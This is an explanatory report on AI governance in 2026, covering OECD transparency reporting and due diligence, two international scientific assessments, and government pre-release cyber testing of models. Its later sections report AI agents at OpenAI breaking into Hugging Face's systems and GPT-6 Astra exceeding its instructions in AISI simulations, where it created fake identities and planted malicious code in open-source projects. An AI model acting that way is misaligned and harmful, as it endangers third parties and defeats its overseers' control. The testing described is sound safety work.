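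A business customer could learn from this that OpenAI has separate requirements for releasing a model and for continuing to develop it, but not how capable a model must be to score "High", how any particular model scored, or whether OpenAI had ever judged a risk unacceptable.

Anthropic's short answer is not evidence of weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's graders gave the company their best mark for sharing information, and its policy is public. But Anthropic has since changed the web page its answers link to, so the OECD's copy of the report no longer shows what the company told readers in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues warn that links to such pages make it hard to track a company's practices over time.

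A full answer can at least provide a record of what a company promised and when. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if its frontier framework revealed a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. If Microsoft later weakens that promise, as Anthropic weakened its own in 2026, anyone can compare the two texts.

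### Is unverified disclosure worth having?

The OECD estimates in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours, and a company can file a report without doing any new testing. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants reported several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues found that the exercise can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. For a small firm with no AI policy, this may be the main value of taking part.

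Supporters also hope that companies will compare themselves with their peers and improve. The first reports were poorly suited to comparison. The 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. The tick-boxes in the second version should make it easier to count, for example, how many developers let a government testing institute examine their systems. The OECD plans to analyse reports received by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

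Peer pressure also requires someone to identify the companies that are falling behind, which companies do not welcome. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. A company with weak safeguards has an obvious reason to prefer a format that does not reveal them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all helped the OECD develop the current format.

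The reports contain good evidence for the objection that answers are selective. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan to do. They described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers could not judge whether the testing worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which invited a company to confirm that it had a practice without explaining it. They recommend that each report state whether an outsider has audited any part of it and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found.

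That change would help more than another set of questions. At present the reports are poor evidence that a model is safe, though they show what a company is willing to put on record and give a customer or journalist something specific to ask about.

### How due diligence ranks harms

The OECD's work on due diligence draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, governments must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims must have access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal duties.

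Under the Guiding Principles, a company respects human rights partly through due diligence, which covers only risks to people, so damage to the company's reputation does not count when it ranks risks. Ordinary corporate risk management also covers risks to the company. In its answer to the OECD, for example, OpenAI says it weighs the likely impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself, and its categories include risks to its reputation.

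Severity depends on three things:

- Scale is how grave the harm is.
- Scope is how many people it affects.
- Irremediability is how far it is impossible to restore the victims to the position they were in before, or an equivalent one.

A harm can be severe without being bad on all three measures. If a company cannot deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreparable if it waited. Likelihood also matters, but a low probability is not a good reason to put off dealing with a possible death.

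A company's responsibility to the victims depends on its part in the harm. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should stop doing so and help remedy the harm. If it is only linked to the harm through a supplier or customer, it should use its influence over that business.

### The OECD's guidance for AI

The OECD applied this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved on 26 January 2026. The OECD published it on 19 February, as Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, records. It is for companies that invest in, develop or use AI, so a bank that buys a chatbot has responsibilities as well as the provider. It follows the six steps that the OECD recommends to every industry:

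1. The company adopts a policy on responsible conduct and makes particular managers responsible for it.
2. It identifies actual and possible harms in its own work and its business relationships, and ranks them by severity and likelihood.
3. It stops, prevents or reduces those harms.
4. It checks whether the measures worked.
5. It reports publicly on what it found and did.
6. It provides a remedy, or helps others to provide one, where it caused or contributed to harm.

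In an invented example, a provider sells a chatbot in a country where it has two million users, but the main language made up very little of the model's training data. Before expanding, the provider asks local pharmacists to test the chatbot. They find dangerous errors in 4% of its answers about medicines, compared with 0.5% in English. About 100,000 users ask about a medicine each month. If each asks once, 4,000 receive a dangerous answer, rather than the 500 expected at the English error rate. The testers also find that the chatbot often gives the wrong deadline for claiming a state benefit, and that its grammar is clumsy.

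| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can the provider put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a medicine | Possible death or lasting injury | Up to 4,000 people a month | Often not |
| Wrong benefit deadline | Several months' lost income | Up to 15,000 people a month | Usually, if it can find them and pay them back |
| Clumsy grammar | Irritation | Most of the two million users | Yes, with a better model |

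The wrong doses come first even though they affect the fewest people. A provider that ranked problems by number of complaints would probably have started with the grammar problems, because people who take a wrong dose may never connect their illness with the chatbot.

The provider could block dosage questions in that language and direct users to a pharmacist until the error rate falls. The pharmacists would then repeat the test with questions written for the country, because a literal translation of an English test could miss local names for medicines. The provider would publish the results and compensate people who were injured.

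A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a heart medicine might not appear in a safety framework, because the error crosses none of the usual capability thresholds. The new Hiroshima questionnaire has a box for companies to tick if they evaluate their systems in several languages, with a space for details. But a provider could truthfully tick it after a first test and keep selling the product unchanged.

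AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from the Australian government office that promotes the OECD's standards, calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, considers the guidance useful because it applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI, but was disappointed that the final text does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. This omission matters most in the second step, where a company that does not know what to look for can follow the process carefully and still miss the worst harm.

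### Complaints to a National Contact Point

The guidance for AI supports the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies. The Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but each government that adheres to them must set up a National Contact Point, such as Australia's AusNCP, to promote them and handle complaints.

A trade union, a campaign group or an affected person can complain to a contact point that a company has not followed the Guidelines. The contact point first decides whether the issue deserves further examination, based partly on the evidence and the complainant's interest in the matter. If it does, the contact point offers to mediate. If the two sides agree, it publishes a report on the outcome. If they fail to agree, or the company refuses to take part, it publishes a statement and can recommend changes. Some contact points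 also state whether the company breached the Guidelines. No contact point can fine a company or order it to withdraw a product.

In the invented case, a patients' association could complain to the contact point in its own country. If that country had not adhered to the Guidelines, the association could complain to the contact point in the provider's home country. The association could cite the 2026 guidance to show what a careful provider would have done. It could also cite the 2023 revision of the Guidelines, which added expectations about harm from technology.

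At least one complaint has involved AI indirectly. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a human rights group, complained to the Swiss contact point about the bank UBS's links to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras and facial recognition systems. The group objected that UBS was connected, through investment funds, to the surveillance of Uyghurs in the Xinjiang region. China does not adhere to the Guidelines, so it has no contact point to hear a case against Hikvision.

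### The incident monitor

Complaints depend on someone linking a harm to a company. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor could help, because it collects news reports of harm involving AI and groups them by event. Software summarises the coverage and labels each event an incident if an AI system has led to harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could.

The OECD's entry of 11 May 2026, *G7 Shares Concerns Over AI-Enabled Cyberattack Risks to Financial Systems*, describes a planned meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss a model that can find weaknesses in financial infrastructure. The software reasonably classed the event as a hazard, because the news report described concerns but no actual harm. However, the entry calls the model "Claude Mutos" instead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so a researcher who searched the summaries for "Mythos" could have missed it.

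The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the official view of the OECD or its members. The monitor's reliance on news coverage is a more serious limitation than an error in one name, which is easy to correct. The number of entries can rise because journalists have become more interested in AI, even if the technology is doing no more harm than before, and an event that no journalist reports is unlikely to appear. The wrong doses in the invented case could go unrecorded for months, particularly in a country with few news outlets. EU law, by contrast, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents themselves.

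## Two international scientific assessments published in 2026

In 2026, two groups of scientists published reviews of AI research for governments. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February, and the United Nations released the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 1 July. Neither group can require companies to hand over data, so both rely on published research and what companies choose to disclose.

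### Who commissioned the reports and who wrote them

The governments that met at Bletchley asked for the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He leads more than 30 writers, most from universities and research institutes. The British government's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat.

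According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one adviser to a separate panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions. The advisers could give only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text.

Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisers then commented on the combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Company staff can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice, but they can also dispute findings about their employer before publication.

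The UN Panel was formed through a more political process. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that advisers to the UN Secretary-General recommended it after spending nearly a year mapping the gaps in international talks on AI. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created the Panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technology had reviewed the candidates (Particle.news, *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*). The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve for three years and represent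 only themselves.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

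According to the UN record of the meeting, the US representative objected that the Panel and the Global Dialogue, which receives its findings, were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

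The US government objects to the Panel's existence, but two Americans sit on it, as do two Chinese members. However, most of the leading providers are American, so the US government is also the one best placed to make them share evidence with the Panel.

Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British representative supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence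 to be credible.

### How the authors weighed evidence and recorded disagreement

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Authors | Over 30 writers under Bengio | 40 members appointed by the Assembly |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI outside the military |
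| Evidence | Research published before December 2025 | Best available in mid-2026 |
| Main text | More than 130 pages | About 40 pages |
| Policy advice | None | Should inform policy without prescribing it |

Bengio and colleagues separate well-documented harms from those that may come later. They consider the evidence robust for harm from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Each chapter on a risk ends by describing the gaps in the evidence. They use four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration, to avoid making a single prediction.

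Where experts disagree, the two assessments describe each position without counting how many experts hold it. For example, they report that some economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

The UN Panel's mandate requires it to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its members declared a "broad consensus" on the text, and no member has to endorse every point. This lets 40 members from very different countries publish together, but readers can't tell how many of them doubted a particular finding.

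The United Nations Panel is more precise about what is unknown, listing seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include the effects on productivity and jobs, how much AI actually helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether governance works. The economic forecasts it reports vary widely. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, others expect national output to be 5% to 7% higher, and in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would respond, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would do little to resolve the disagreement.

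The Panel published the document less than four months after its first meeting on 3 March, and the text shows signs of haste. The summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the starting year as 1940. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the document initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

### What the mandates exclude

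Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to "the non-military domain". The Panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate. A model that finds software flaws is within the Panel's remit when a criminal or a bank uses it but outside it when an army does, even though the provider, the model and the safeguards may be the same. Governments will need other sources to learn what a company's products could do in a war.

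Neither group is supposed to recommend policy. Bengio and colleagues keep to this fairly strictly and describe what companies and governments already do. The Panel is less strict and wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that a UN platform is a "promising option" for talks between developers and governments, and that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help.

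Most of these suggestions are mild, but two would enlarge the UN's own role, which gives some support to the American complaint about overreach. The complaint about regulation is misplaced, though, because the Panel can't regulate anyone.

### What the companies know and governments do not

Both groups found that the companies being assessed hold most of the evidence. A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems arose in training and how the model performed in internal tests. Governments mostly see what developers choose to share from tests the developers designed.

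Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with their own research. Few can afford to check a company's results by training a leading model themselves, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Researchers can also train a small program to read a model's internal activity and estimate, for instance, whether its answers are honest. For a closed model, this works only if the company lets a trusted evaluator see that activity.

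The secrecy that protects trade secrets and security can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material in training. A government that sees neither the data nor the tests cannot tell why a company is keeping them secret.

The gap affects the scientific reports too. In a passage on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the Panel reported that advanced models had found many previously unknown software flaws, one of them 27 years old. The passage relied mainly on Anthropic's own announcement and technical report, and on an account by Mozilla, which had used the model to find bugs in Firefox. Neither international group had access comparable to the eleven weeks that METR later spent inside Anthropic.

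*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the Panel's wording also relieves companies of responsibility. The Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who develop and train them. According to Salvaggio, official definitions have gradually moved in this direction since 2019, and Salvaggio expects the change to carry over into policy. The criticism fits the definition better than the report as a whole, since the Panel also wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

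### Thin evidence that governance works

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effect is rarely measured. Some include no way to measure it, and others count inputs, such as money spent or people trained, which are weak evidence of whether anyone is safer.

Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded that outsiders have seldom assessed whether companies comply with their safety frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. The new laws in the EU, South Korea and California were too recent to judge.

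This lack of evidence doesn't show that the measures fail, since a framework may have prevented a disaster that nobody can observe. But it also means that a company can't fairly cite its framework as proof of safety. Regulators with legal powers at least leave a record that researchers can study. The Panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, and this analysis was the basis for a method of assessing effects on human rights.

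### How far the two reports confirm each other

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main conclusions, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that governance instruments are fragmented.

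Their agreement on these points is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings. But it shows that the conclusions are acceptable to a wider group, since the Panel's broad consensus includes members from the United States, China, Russia and many developing countries.

The reports differ most in scope. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from their second edition, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work, and covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in more depth. The Panel covers benefits as well as harms and pays more attention to people far from the companies' headquarters. It reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, in places where patients could get follow-up treatment. It also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern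 Ethiopia, has mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of governing a technology that changes faster than researchers can study it. It develops in four steps:

1. A company releases a more capable model, often within months of the last one.
2. Evidence of harm takes longer. People have to use the model, someone has to notice and record what goes wrong, and researchers need data that the company may hold.
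3. Meanwhile use spreads. Hospitals and businesses come to rely on the model, or the company publishes its weights and can't recall them.
4. By the time the evidence is good, it may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

A government that acts at the first step may impose a useless or harmful rule, but by the fourth step it may be too late to act.

The Safety Report's assessment of loss of control became outdated within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)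 that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system.

The two statements are compatible because people did stop the agents. But the research behind the February report was more than half a year old by then. The Panel drew cautious conclusions from the incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

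### When acting early costs more than waiting

Suppose that compulsory outside testing would cost $40 million a year, and that there is a 10% chance that new models are dangerous, in which case a year without testing would lead to $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that a year of research would settle whether the danger is real. If testing prevents half the damage, requiring it now, rather than waiting for the research, avoids an expected $50 million of damage (10% of $500 million), which is $10 million more than the testing costs.

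| Invented situation | Expected cost of acting now | Expected damage avoided | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing prevents half the damage | $40 million | $50 million | Act |
| Testing prevents only 30% | $40 million | $30 million | Wait |
| Testing prevents half, but the government can't repeal the rule for five years | $184 million | $50 million | Wait |
| The same rule, but a year's delay causes damage for five years | $184 million | $250 million | Act |

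The $184 million is the first year's $40 million plus a 90% chance of paying for four more years of unnecessary testing. Acting early costs more when the danger is unlikely, the rule works badly or the government can't easily withdraw it, while waiting costs more when the damage lasts, as it could after a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Nobody knows these numbers well, and both groups found limited evidence on how well such rules work.

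According to the Panel, at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and this use has grown much faster than the evidence on its safety. Studies have recorded harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and court cases allege that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths.

A broad early ban could also do harm. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice but underperformed when later tested without it. A tutoring version that gave guided hints improved practice by 127% and reduced the later loss. Banning every chatbot would have kept pupils from using the helpful version as well as the harmful one. The Panel warned that banning all use by minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care.

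The calculation also assumes that a year of waiting will produce an answer. If the company keeps the relevant data to itself, the government may learn nothing in that year. This favours early rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports, disclosure of test results and protection for whistleblowers. They cost less than most restrictions and improve later decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures, though it is too soon to know how useful the information will be.

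At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was his own political conclusion, and the Panel's evidence supports it better for some measures than for others.

### What the Geneva Dialogue did with the findings

The Panel presented its report to governments within a week, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the UN (2026), the General Assembly had created the Dialogue and the Panel in the same resolution, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it a "dialogue of dialogues", and that officials stressed it would complement existing initiatives without centralising them. Military AI was also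 outside the Dialogue's remit.

The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled one hour for the Panel's presentation on the first morning, followed by government speeches and thematic sessions. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

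The discussions resulted in a summary by the two chairs, which also records where views were converging. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. CADE's list does not include independent testing of frontier models or access to companies' data, the areas where the Panel had found governments most dependent on the companies.

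Many governments came with more immediate concerns. A country without the computing power or staff to use AI may reasonably care more about getting them than about inspecting AI laboratories in California. In February, China had asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the Panel had promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes. In November it published a brief on the subject. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its main finding, that countries can benefit from AI without developing their own frontier models. The Panel also found that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how well a foreign model performs in its own languages. A government can do this without waiting for the provider to share its results.

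## Government testing of models before release

Government AI institutes can test models themselves, sometimes before public release, whereas the scientific panels had to rely on evidence that others published. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Both normally need the company's consent to test an unreleased model, but the European Commission's AI Office can demand access.

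### What happens during a test

CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for dangers to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). AISI tests models before and after release.

For cyber tests, the institutes often examine a model with some of its safeguards switched off, such as the classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. This shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, but the result doesn't describe the product on sale. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a model can take over a network when told to, while others measure behaviour, such as whether it attacks something nobody told it to touch.

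AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen the safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also mentions coordination with national security experts. AISI tracks how fast models improve so that governments can prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

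The public learns the results of testing from a blog post or a technical report, which can be published after the model's release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, but did not publish its findings until 28 September.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sets of tests. In the first, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. For the harder tasks, AISI averaged the results of five attempts, each using up to 50 million tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

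A real attack takes many steps across many machines, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack in three of them and was the first to do so.

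NIST and AISI reported results for more models on the same network in July:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

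AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-guarded bank. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which imitates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI could not tell whether it could have attacked the equipment. Its results on "The Last Ones" were still improving at the token limit, and an attacker who paid for more computing might do better.

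"The Last Ones" also contains a route planted for the attacker to find. AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its design went through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, which weakens the objection that models succeed only on networks with a planted route.

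### Where AISI and OpenAI got different results

In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour by asking it only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could not harm a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, which other people's software might then have used. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), the attacks occurred in 29.2% of the simulations.

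OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise, and AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. But a customer who read only the company's document would not have known about the hacking result, which is a good reason to have a second tester who chooses different questions.

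### The international network and its joint tests

AI institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) built on a declaration from the Seoul summit that May.

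After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

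Members have tested models together since the beginning. The British and American institutes examined an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024. In a wider exercise in July 2025, members worked on methods for testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to AISI.

Two institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the technology appears to be advancing. If one institute stops a model after 10 million tokens and another after 100 million, their scores are not comparable.

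The network completed its first guidance on such problems in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists what the guidance covers, including the choice of benchmark, the model's settings, the scoring rules and how hard testers try to draw out the model's best performance. The network's members had no common guidance for its first 20 months, so their earlier results need careful comparison.

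Language is harder to standardise. A translated question may be easier or more awkward than the original, and graders may be better at judging answers in one language than another. The model may also behave differently across languages, as the UN Panel found for unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. If a model refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Swahili, testers working in each language would correctly reach different conclusions about its safety.

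In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

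The testers called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based its overall score on a single benchmark. Still, the assessment gave people some independent evidence about the model's risks before its weights were released and could no longer be recalled.

### The American summer of 2026

The United States tried to put early access on a firmer footing in June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works as follows:

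1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its hacking ability. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They may include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses.

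The 30 days therefore come before release to partners, and the public may wait longer. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with protections that diverted some dangerous queries to an older model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. It cited national security and told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

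The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Americans could still use the models in theory, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) explains in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that a company could hardly check the nationality of every user of a widely distributed product at short notice. Anthropic withdrew both models, which returned on 1 July.

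The reason for the directive is disputed. According to one account in the CFR article, Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a different suspicion, that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. It also criticises the action as arbitrary and after the fact.

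The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because the government had abolished the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Sam Altman had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but that day OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

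### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

The government says companies take part by choice. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

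The disclaimer may have been legally necessary. The order names no statute that would support compulsory permits, and Just Security, a legal commentary site, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statute behind it.

Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

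Conner's argument fits the GPT-5.6 launch well. OpenAI changed its plans against its stated preference and waited until the government was satisfied, roughly as a licence applicant would. The argument is harder to apply to the framework itself, which the White House says it completed on 1 August but has not published. If a company refused to take part and released a covered model anyway, the outcome would show whether the system is really voluntary.

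If this is licensing, companies lack some of its usual protections, such as published criteria and the right to appeal a refusal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to write the power into law, with disclosure and access to the courts. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for information about the framework, including its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

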